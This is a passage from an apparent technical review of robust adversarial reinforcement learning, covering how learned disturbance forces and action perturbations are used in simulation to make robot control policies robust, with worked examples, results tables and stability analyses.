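The method assumes that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Suppose the simulated cart has a mass of 50 kg and the real cart has a mass of 60 kg. When the motor pushes with 120 N, the simulated cart accelerates at 2.4 m/s² and the real one at 2.0 m/s². A backward force of 20 N on the simulated cart removes the difference, since (120 − 20)/50 = 2.0. The required force is the missing mass times the real acceleration, so a motor force of 240 N requires 40 N. An adversary limited to 30 N can therefore imitate the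 heavier cart only at accelerations up to 3 m/s².

Friction works similarly, except that it matters where the force acts. If the floor presses on a foot with 500 N, lowering the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the friction force by 150 N at the sole, and only while the foot slides. An adversary that applied the same 150 N at the hip, 0.9 m higher, would also twist the body with a torque of 135 N·m that a slippery floor would not produce.

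For a robot with several joints, the equations of motion have one line for each independent way it can move. A modelling error leaves a list $d$ of missing forces and torques, one per line. The adversary can reproduce the error exactly only if

$$d=J^{\top}w\quad\text{for some }w\text{ with }\|w\|\le F$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the pushed points move when the robot's joints and torso move. Take Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot. It moves in a vertical plane and has six joints, and its torso can shift forwards, rise and tilt, which makes nine independent movements. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push each foot in two directions, so it controls four numbers. A wrong torso mass or a weak knee motor generally produces a list of nine that no choice of those four can match.

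Other errors fit the premise even less well. A late motor command acts like adding the old command at every joint and subtracting the new one, and pushes on two feet cannot generally reproduce that. A hole in the floor removes the entire force supporting the robot, which is probably far larger than any $F$ a designer would choose. The adversary can also apply forces that no wrong parameter would cause. For example, friction always opposes sliding, but the adversary may push with the slide at one step and against it at the next.

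A policy can handle an error without having been trained on that exact error. For example, a gait that withstands pushes at the feet may also carry a heavier torso, perhaps because it keeps the feet wider apart, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### One round of training

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning starts with two randomly initialised networks and repeats the following round:

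1. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of rollouts in which both policies act at every step, and record the states, both players' actions and both rewards.
2. Pass only the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards to an ordinary training algorithm, which updates the protagonist. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new rollouts, again with both policies acting.
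4. Pass the states, the adversary's forces and the negative rewards to the same algorithm, which updates the adversary. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. Start the next round with both updated policies.

At deployment, the designer discards the adversary and keeps the protagonist.

Because step 2 leaves out the forces, the protagonist's training algorithm treats them as part of the dynamics. The simulator needs a second player, but the algorithm can stay the same. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed one could adapt to its particular behaviour.

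Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, update both players from the same batch instead of alternating between them. They estimate that this halves the number of rollouts. The drawback is that neither player ever learns against a fixed opponent.

### Results on five simulated tasks

Pinto and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. Both players used small networks with two layers of 64 units. The researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change a policy, and trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method in the ordinary environment, with no adversary.

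| Task | Where the adversary pushed | TRPO alone | TRPO with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

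The adversary raised the best return by 7 per cent on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent on Walker2d, and lowered it by about 1 per cent on Swimmer and Hopper. The average return over all 50 policies was higher with the adversary on all four tasks, and returns on Hopper varied much less between training runs. The adversary therefore mainly prevented bad training runs on Swimmer and Hopper.

Robustness does not explain the gains without any disturbance. TRPO alone cannot have found the best policy for the ordinary environment, because training with the adversary produced a better one. The adversary evidently helped the search for a good policy, perhaps by forcing the protagonist to try more situations.

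Pinto and colleagues first tested robustness by freezing each trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it. The policies that had trained with an adversary did better, as expected when the test repeats the kind of disturbance used in training. The tests with changed physics bear more directly on the premise. They ran the policies at torso masses and friction coefficients different from the single values used in training. When the mass changed, adversarially trained policies kept more of their return on the pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Changed friction sharply reduced the returns of the ordinary policies but had less effect on the adversarially trained ones. When both changed together, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies scored higher for most combinations. The tests left out Swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect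 it.

These results support the premise, since the policies had been trained only against forces. They do not show that the adversary has to learn, because the only baseline was trained in a single undisturbed environment. Random pushes or varied masses might have worked as well. Updating the adversary also takes rollouts, so training both methods for the same number of iterations may use different amounts of simulation.

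The learned forces make physical sense. On the pendulum task, when the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay under the pole and could run off the end of its track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down. On the hopper task, the adversary held the foot back while it was in the air and lifted it while it was on the ground. The lifting reduces grip much as a slippery floor would.

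### Interfering with the command

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the motor command instead of pushing the body. They define two forms, each with a single setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic form, the adversary's action $\bar a$ sometimes replaces the protagonist's action $a$:

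$$\text{executed action}=\begin{cases}a&\text{with probability }1-\alpha\\ \bar a&\text{with probability }\alpha\end{cases}$$

In the noisy form, the robot always executes a blend:

$$\text{executed action}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 0.8, the adversary chooses −1, and $\alpha=0.1$. With replacement, the motor receives −1 on about one step in ten and 0.8 on the rest. With blending, it receives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 on every step. The average command is 0.62 either way, but replacement causes occasional jolts while blending causes a constant drag. Tessler and colleagues therefore compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a wrong mass. The cart example supports the second comparison, because if the adversary chooses 0, a blend with $\alpha=0.1$ leaves 90 per cent of the command, and the cart accelerates as if it were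 11 per cent heavier.

Replacement also amounts to an uncertainty set. Whatever the protagonist does, the next state comes from

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,P_0(s'\mid s,\nu(s))$$

and the rewards mix in the same way. Tessler and colleagues show that this set is rectangular. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to sets defined by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. With $\alpha=0.1$, no probability can change by more than 0.1. If a stride normally ends in a fall 2 per cent of the time, the adversary can raise that to at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 per cent. It can reach that limit only if some command available to the robot makes it fall for certain.

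The two forms also call for different policies. With replacement, some best policy always picks the same action in a given state, because the adversary's choice has no effect on the steps when the protagonist's action goes through. With blending, the best policy may have to choose at random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state problem whose reward is the square of the executed action, so 1 and −1 are equally good. If the protagonist always chooses 1, an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ chooses −1, and the reward is $0.8^2=0.64$. If the protagonist picks 1 or −1 by a coin toss, the adversary cannot reliably oppose its action, and the expected reward is at least $0.9^2=0.81$.

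They give an algorithm for replacement that provably converges in problems with finitely many states. Each round finds the protagonist's best response and then moves the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the most harmful action in each state. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.95 for $\eta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The proof does not cover blending or neural networks, both of which the deep version of the algorithm uses.

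That version builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$. The adversary adjusts its own policy towards a lower $Q$. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and in the next state the protagonist's action has a value of 50 and the adversary's has a value of 20. Ordinary DDPG would train $Q$ towards 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. With replacement at $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20) = 43.3. With blending, the target uses the value of the blended command. If that value is 46, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4.

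Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of protagonist to adversary updates and three exploration methods. They trained five policies per combination and tested each for 100 episodes, without an adversary, at masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. Blending was often competitive but followed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could alter its performance radically.

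Tessler and colleagues then applied $\alpha=0.1$ to other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. In most of them, both forms beat ordinary DDPG with and without disturbances. The clearest failure was InvertedPendulum, where replacement did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary with this much control keeps the protagonist from learning to balance the pole at all.

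### Forces, masses and commands compared

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, supply the comparisons missing from the original experiments. They trained DDPG policies in several ways on a single pendulum and a double one, with 20 training runs per method, and removed every adversary before testing. One test applied a constant sideways force to the pendulum, and another changed the masses of its parts with no force at all. On the single pendulum, the average costs were as follows (lower is better):

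| Disturbance in training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Masses varied at random | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Learned force, at most 2.5 | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Action replaced, $\alpha=0.1$ | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action blended, $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

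Training against the learned force gave no protection here against changed masses, contrary to the premise, and hardly any against a constant force. Varying the masses during training gave the best protection against changed masses, partly because the training range covered every mass tested, but the worst against the constant force. The action-robust policies did badly even with no disturbance, which is consistent with the trouble Tessler and colleagues had on a similar task.

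The double pendulum gave nearly the opposite result. It is harder to balance, and the episode ends with a penalty when it falls. Training with random forces had the lowest cost of the six methods in eight of nine combinations of masses. It did better there than training with varied masses, even though the varied masses again covered the whole test range. Training against forces can therefore prepare a policy for a wrong mass, as the premise requires, but the forces did not have to come from a learned adversary. The learned adversary did best only under strong pushes. At a constant force of 4, policies trained against it had the lowest cost of the six methods, 5.13, whereas random forces did best up to a force of 2.

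The random forces were not matched in strength to the learned ones. Their typical size was 3 on both tasks, above the learned adversary's limit of 2.5 on the single pendulum and below its limit of 5 on the double pendulum. This mismatch may account for some of the contrast between the two tasks.

### The adversary's design as an assumption

Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every parameter that might differ between simulator and reality, so they propose training against an adversary. But the designer then has to list the forces the adversary can apply. For example, the hopper's adversary pushes the foot, and the cheetah's pushes the torso as well. Pinto and colleagues treat this as an advantage because it lets the designer aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. They contrast it with the "naive" design that gives both players the same controls, like a student and an instructor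 fighting over a dual-control car. Tessler and colleagues adopted essentially that shared-control design two years later.

A friction range specifies one cause of a mismatch, while an adversary specifies the effects and can therefore cover causes that nobody thought of. For example, the unexpected 5 kg box on the robot's shoulder presses down with about 49 N. An adversary that may push the shoulder with up to 60 N can imitate the box while the robot stands still, even though no parameter in the simulator represents a box. An adversary that pushes only the feet gives the robot little practice with such a load, because the ground absorbs much of any push on a planted foot. The designer must therefore already suspect that loads may appear on the shoulder to choose it as a place for the adversary to push.

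The limit on the adversary's strength also works like the width of a randomisation range. Gu and colleagues call it a difficulty level and tune it until the protagonist gets enough adversarial practice but can still reach its usual performance. As in automatic domain randomisation, the learner's ability determines the limit, which may therefore be lower or higher than the strength of the disturbances at deployment.

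Tessler and colleagues count it as a major advantage that their method needs only $\alpha$ and no explicit uncertainty set, but they concede that it cannot handle every kind of worst case. The choice of $\alpha$ still implies a set, and one can work out what that set excludes. With $\alpha=0.1$, blending can reduce a command of 0.8 to 0.62 at worst, so it does not cover a motor that has lost 30 per cent of its strength and delivers 0.56. Neither form covers a sideways shove if the robot has no motor that could move it sideways. Choosing $\alpha=0.1$ is as specific an assumption about the real robot as choosing a friction range of 0.3 to 0.8, but it is harder to check against measurements.

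Some adversaries alter the observations rather than the physics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds.

### Which states end up in the data

An adversary that acts during rollouts changes the training data as well as the objective. Suppose a walking robot corrects a fifth of its torso's tilt at every step, and the adversary adds one degree per step. Starting upright, the robot leans by 1 degree after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.4 after three, and it settles at 5 degrees. A good walker would almost never reach such states in undisturbed rollouts, such as those RAPO collects. A policy trained with the adversary practises walking at a lean of 5 degrees and recovering from it.

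*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training methods, groups robust adversarial reinforcement learning with domain randomisation because both collect rollouts in deliberately altered physical environments. It puts adversaries that falsify observations in another group because they leave the environment's dynamics unchanged.

The altered data can also hinder learning. If the adversary always topples the robot by the twentieth step, the protagonist learns nothing about later steps. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces heavily bias the sampling and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent success altogether.

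To find out how much of the benefit comes from these states, Tessler and colleagues let the protagonist act alone during data collection and included the adversary only when calculating values and updates. With blending, most of the improvement remained, and having the adversary in the rollouts added only a little stability. With replacement, the improvement depended on having the adversary in both data collection and the calculations. The adversary's interference apparently also served as exploration, because policies trained with replacement beat ordinary DDPG even without added exploration noise.

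To give the adversary still more influence over the rollouts, Pinto and colleagues propose "super-powers" that the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass. They justify these powers by the fact that the adversary operates in a simulated environment. Unlike a physical robot, a simulated one can have a body's mass changed between one step and the next, and can be returned undamaged to its starting position after a fall.

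## Why adversarial training can be unstable or too cautious

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning seeks an equilibrium between a protagonist policy and an adversary policy, but updating them in turn does not always reach one. The two may keep adapting to each other without converging, or the adversary may become so strong that the protagonist stops improving. A protagonist that performs well against the adversary it trained with can also fail against a different one.

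### Two learners going in circles

Suppose a robot walks east in a crosswind. The protagonist controls the robot's lean $x$ towards the north, and the adversary controls the wind $y$ from the north. Negative values mean a lean towards the south or a wind from the south. The protagonist's reward is $xy$, which is positive when the robot leans into the wind. The protagonist tries to raise this reward and the adversary tries to lower it. At the equilibrium, $x=y=0$, the robot is upright and the air is still.

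From any other point, each player's improvement gives the other a reason to change. When the wind blows from the north, the robot leans north, so the adversary turns the wind to the south and the robot has to follow. If both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, the new values are $x'=x+hy$ and $y'=y-hx$, and therefore

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With a step size of $h=0.1$, the distance grows by only half a per cent per step, but after 500 steps the players are 12 times as far away as at the start. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it.

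If the players alternate, the adversary responds to the new lean, so $y'=y-hx'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2+hxy$ stays constant, and the pair $(x,y)$ moves around an ellipse. Starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$ with $h=0.1$, its distance from the origin stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 however long training lasts. The designer's final lean depends on when training stops, but the average lean over many turns is close to zero, which is why some remedies average over past policies.

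Penalising the adversary for strong winds can stop the cycling. If the protagonist's reward becomes $xy+y^2/4$, the same simultaneous steps with $h=0.1$ reduce the distance to the equilibrium by about 2 per cent per step on average. Pinto and colleagues' adversary has no such penalty, although rewards in real tasks may have enough curvature to damp the cycling.

### How training can destabilise a linear system

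A fee does not make training safe by itself, as Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They studied linear systems with quadratic costs. The simplest case has a single number $s$ as its state:

$$s_{t+1}=c\,s_t+w_t$$

The factor $c$ already includes the protagonist's control, and $|c|<1$ means that the state decays to zero without disturbances. At each step the adversary receives a reward of $s_t^2$ minus a penalty of $g^2w_t^2$ for its disturbance $w_t$.

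Suppose $c$ is positive and the adversary pushes with $w=1$ at every step. The state settles at $1/(1-c)$, so the adversary earns $1/(1-c)^2$ per step and pays $g^2$. If $g$ is below $1/(1-c)$, it makes a profit on every step and can continue forever, which makes the worst-case cost infinite. For negative $c$, it gets the same result by reversing the push at every step. No other pattern of pushes does better in the long run, so the worst case is finite once

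$$g>\frac{1}{1-|c|}$$

The threshold is 2 for $c=0.5$ and 10 for $c=0.9$. Take $g=5$ and a starting state of 1. Without disturbances, the total cost is 1.33 for $c=0.5$ and 5.26 for $c=0.9$, so both policies look acceptable. With the worst disturbance, the total cost rises only to 1.36 for $c=0.5$ but has no upper limit for $c=0.9$.

Zhang and colleagues state the general condition with the H-infinity norm from control engineering, which measures how much a system can amplify a disturbance. After weighting by costs and the adversary's penalties, the norm must be below 1. In one of their examples, the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step, and the initial policy reduces this factor to 0.63, which makes the system stable. They then freeze the policy and train the adversary, whose pushes grow in proportion to the state and raise the factor to 1, where the state stops shrinking.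 At that point the adversary's reward per step is about 22 times the squared state and its penalty is about 13 times, so it keeps pushing harder and the system becomes unstable. The example uses exact gradients and tiny steps, so the instability does not come from noisy data or large updates.

A better initial policy does not always help. In a second example, the policy meets the condition and the adversary settles on a finite best response. Zhang and colleagues then freeze the adversary and train the protagonist for a long time. Because the rewards add up to zero, the adversary's penalties count as the protagonist's gain. These penalties grow with the state, so the protagonist increases its total reward by controlling the system less and less, until the state grows without limit.

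The proposed remedy retrains the adversary to its best response before each small update to the protagonist. If the initial policy meets the condition, this procedure provably keeps the system stable and approaches the equilibrium with an error proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of protagonist updates. A policy that fails the condition must first be trained to reduce its H-infinity norm. After such training, even alternating single updates of the protagonist and adversary converged in the first example. The proof assumes linear dynamics, so it does not apply to a neural network controlling a walking robot.

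A hard limit on force, like the one Pinto and colleagues use, rules out infinite costs in the scalar example. An adversary limited to $|w|\le F$ can push the state no further than $F/(1-|c|)$. But with $c=0.9$, that is ten times $F$, which could be enough to topple a robot.

### An adversary that leaves nothing to learn

Knocking a robot over is usually easier than keeping it upright. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) make this point about systems that are hard to stabilise in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, and warn that too strong an adversary can reduce robustness. Lee and Lee also note that the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist. If every rollout ends in the same failure, no action turns out better than expected, so training has nothing to reinforce.

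*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a training failure in a simulated motorway task. The protagonist had to merge from a ramp while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 training iterations, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist arrived. From then on, the protagonist always drove into the end of the ramp, and its reward stayed at the lowest possible value.

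Weaker adversaries avoid this problem but may add too little robustness. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) blended an adversary's command into the protagonist's, giving the adversary a share of either 1 or 20 per cent. The larger share clearly reduced returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the unmodified environment, while the smaller share preserved them. When the test changed parameters such as mass, most policies trained with the larger share kept more of their original return.

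*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a simulated car trained to keep or change lanes while an adversary could alter its acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values. Under zero-sum rewards, some protagonists became too cautious, and others never recovered from early failures. The adversary also tended to apply the maximum disturbance all the time, which made it predictable, so the protagonist adapted to that disturbance and coped badly with others.

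Ma and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the maximum. This made it partly cooperative, since it earned more by using weaker disturbances when these were enough to make the car fail. They combined both reward schemes with two training procedures: the usual alternation and fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

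The bonus worked best with fictitious self-play. Over 500 rollouts per test, this combination had no collisions under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Two further tests limited how fast the steering could turn, to approximate a real test vehicle, and varied the distances to the axles. In these tests, most adversarially trained policies earned less driving reward and were less safe than ordinarily trained ones, but the combination was safer and lost only a little reward. Policies trained by alternation remained poor overall, even with the bonus. The comparison may somewhat understate how well these policies can perform, because the adversarial methods used batches a tenth the size of the baseline's to keep training times similar.

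### Overfitting to one adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) also uses a robot in a crosswind to show the limits of training against a single adversary. If the adversary's wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall once the adversary is gone. Having the adversary pick a random direction at every step does not solve the problem, because its pushes cancel out on average and the robot never practises walking in a strong, persistent wind that could come from either side. Drawing a new friction value at every stride has the same drawback.

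Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one for each rollout. If the protagonist learns to counter one of them, another can gain by pushing the other way. In their experiments, the adversaries added at most 0.25 to motor commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The adversaries initially differed only in their random starting weights.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Protagonists trained against three kept most of their return after a swap. The three adversaries could simply have been weaker, so the tests with changed physics are more informative. The table gives average returns over ten training runs with friction at its highest on some body parts and its lowest on the rest.

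| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using a population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper, a moderate one on HalfCheetah and almost none on Ant. In a separate test that scaled torso mass and overall friction, training against a single adversary lowered the Hopper return from 1,182 to 1,094, while training against three raised it to 2,039. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues had more success with one adversary because they chose by hand where it could push.

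Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where its policy had specialised in low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. Moving the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 made it the most robust method on that robot too. Populations of adversaries avoided this problem, but the number of adversaries has to be chosen. On Hopper, returns rose up to three adversaries and roughly declined after that, possibly because a fixed amount of simulation leaves less training data for each adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations help.

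### Changing how the players learn

A population approximates a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to whole policies. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, pursue the same idea by adding random noise to every update. For the protagonist's weights $\theta$, the step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\zeta$$

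where $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise and $\zeta$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. The adversary does the same with the sign of the gradient reversed. The weights thus wander over many good policies instead of heading for one.

A small game shows why adding noise to the players' updates can help. The protagonist chooses $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, and the protagonist's reward is $(xy)^2-xy$, with an equilibrium at $x=y=0$. At $x=1$ and $y=0.5$ both gradients are zero, so neither player moves. The adversary has made its best response, but the protagonist has made its worst possible choice, earning −0.25 when $x=0$ would earn 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient play ends at such points whenever it starts with $xy>0.5$, whereas noisy updates move towards the equilibrium on average.

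They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, using an adversary that supplied 10 per cent of the motor command. Under changed masses and friction, the noisy version beat two gradient methods, and it succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' training had failed. But noisy updates without any adversary did about as well as the full method, so much of the benefit may come from a wider search for good policies rather than from training against an adversary.

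In Stackelberg training, the protagonist is a leader that moves first and the adversary is a follower that responds, much as a designer fixes a policy before it is used in the world. The protagonist's gradient includes the adversary's expected response. In the crosswind game with a fee, the adversary's best response to a lean of $x$ is a wind of $-2x$, which makes the reward $-x^2$. A protagonist that anticipates this moves straight towards $x=0$ without circling.

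Huang and colleagues combine these updates with a less hostile adversary, which maximises

$$\mu\,(-J_{\text{protagonist}})+(1-\mu)\,J_{\text{best}}$$

Here $J_{\text{best}}$ is the return of a third policy that trains separately in the adversary's current environment. With $\mu=1$ the game is zero-sum. With $\mu=0.5$ the adversary maximises half the protagonist's regret, so it gets no reward for blocking the lane completely. If it creates an aggressive driver that a better policy could get past for a return of 80, it gets a reward of 40 as long as the protagonist still scores 0.

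With $\mu=0.5$, the merging car learned to cross quickly to the far lane, and it coped with other drivers' aggressiveness much better than policies from zero-sum or ordinary training. In a second task, a simulated lunar lander had to cope with delayed commands. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 made the lander too cautious. A version that adjusted $\mu$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. At the same $\mu$, results also varied less between training runs with Stackelberg updates than with ordinary ones. However, Stackelberg updates need a lot of computation because they use a matrix of second derivatives, which has 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 weights.

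### Making the adversary stronger over time

Other remedies keep the zero-sum game but adjust the adversary during training. Liu and colleagues vary the adversary's share of the motor command based on how far its action is from the protagonist's, relative to the recent average distance. They built their method on soft actor-critic and report that its policies handled changed parameters better than those trained with soft actor-critic alone. Curriculum adversarial training instead increases the adversary's strength on a schedule set by hand.

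Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, keep the maximum force constant and make the adversary more rational over time. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), starts with an adversary that pushes at random. A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it prefers harmful pushes:

$$\nu(w\mid s)\propto e^{-Q(s,w)/\tau}$$

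where $Q(s,w)$ is the protagonist's expected return after push $w$. Suppose one push leads to a return of 40 and another to 60. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 5 it does so 98 per cent of the time. QARL lowers the temperature in small steps, as long as the protagonist's return stays above a chosen threshold.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and deliberately used strong adversaries. They first trained a new adversary against each trained protagonist, then removed the adversary and varied properties such as mass and friction. The table shows changes relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary.

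| Method | Against a new adversary | Changed physics, no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Robust adversarial RL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Strength raised by hand-set schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Strength raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Against a new adversary, four of the five methods did worse than ordinary training, although they were meant to prepare for that situation. Only QARL improved on both measures. The two strength schedules also start gently, so a gentle start does not explain QARL's lead. QARL may do better because its early adversary can already push hard, but only in random directions, so the protagonist practises recovering from large disturbances before it faces well-aimed ones.

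In a maze with a side wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg while moving the others. It reached its goal in winds up to four times as strong as in training. The robot trained with the original method settled on a poor policy. Of the other methods, only the automatic strength schedule sometimes succeeded in such winds.

### Do the methods hold up in other tests?

The original method and the population version have done less well in independent tests. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared both with PPO and soft actor-critic on a simulated cart-pole. The original adversarial method did best when random noise disturbed the motor commands, but plain PPO withstood sudden, sustained disturbances best overall. Most other differences were small. Glossop tested only disturbances, not changes to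 the cart's physical parameters, and the scoring sometimes favoured policies that failed quickly.

In a 2026 comparison, Kim and Sreenath also found the original method unstable under changed dynamics. Lee and Lee add that existing ways of stabilising the game need extra tuning and computation. Confining the adversary to the motor commands limits the damage it can do, but they think this suits errors in the commands better than lasting changes in the dynamics. Their remedy uses the ratio of cost to disturbance, which the threshold $1/(1-|c|)$ also describes in the scalar example.

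*RobustRLlib*, the library by Chen and colleagues, still includes the original method. The more complex remedies have had fewer outside tests. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes QARL as the state of the art and uses it as a baseline, along with the original method, Langevin noise and the hand-set schedule. Its baselines, like those in Reddi and colleagues' comparison, do not include domain randomisation.

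*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, as the adversary. The model generates difficult trajectories on which policies are trained. In most of the simulated environments, these policies outperformed both domain randomisation and M2TD3, which trains for the worst case within a predefined uncertainty set. The paper suggests that they did better because the trajectories are hard but still plausible under the environment's dynamics. The inverted pendulum task could not separate the methods because plain PPO already reached the maximum score of 1,000.

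## What these methods require of a simulator

All the robot policies described so far learned mainly in simulation. Varying the parameters of a simulator and training an adversary inside it make similar demands on it:

| Condition | Randomised parameters | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The right system | A model of this robot and its surroundings | The same |
| Access | Parameters that the designer can change between rollouts | A way to apply forces or alter commands at every step |
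| Adequate equations | Some parameter setting roughly reproduces the real error | Some permitted force or command roughly reproduces it |
| Speed | Millions of steps, often hundreds of millions | The same, plus the adversary's own rollouts |

An adversary does not need a simulator with changeable parameters, unless the designer also lets it alter friction or mass during a rollout. Leaving these parameters fixed can save time. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the successor to Isaac Gym, in which a training program can read the robots' states and write their motor commands directly on the graphics processor, but must still set friction coefficients, masses and joint properties through the central processor. An adversary that alters only motor commands therefore avoids the slower route needed to draw a new mass for every rollout.

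A simulator's speed matters because reinforcement learning takes so many steps. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a small four-legged robot to gallop and trot with up to 7 million simulated steps per policy, or about 12 hours of robot time. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used 983 million steps for a humanoid, or about 91 days of walking, spread over 4,096 simulated copies. If each step took one second to compute, a single copy of the simulator would need 81 days for the four-legged robot and 31 years for the humanoid.

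### Parameter changes as extra torques

A designer can check the first, second and fourth conditions before training. It is much harder to know whether the simulator's equations can express the real error. Cha and colleagues approach this question through the equations of motion, which a simulator solves at every step. For joint angles $q$, they are

$$M\ddot q+C+G+\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{motor}}$$

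Here $M\ddot q$ is the torque that accelerates the limbs, $C$ covers the forces that moving limbs exert on each other, $G$ is the effect of gravity, $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ is the effect of the ground, and $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ is the torque the motors deliver. The list $q$ also includes the torso's position and tilt, so some of the "torques" are forces on the torso, where no motor acts directly.

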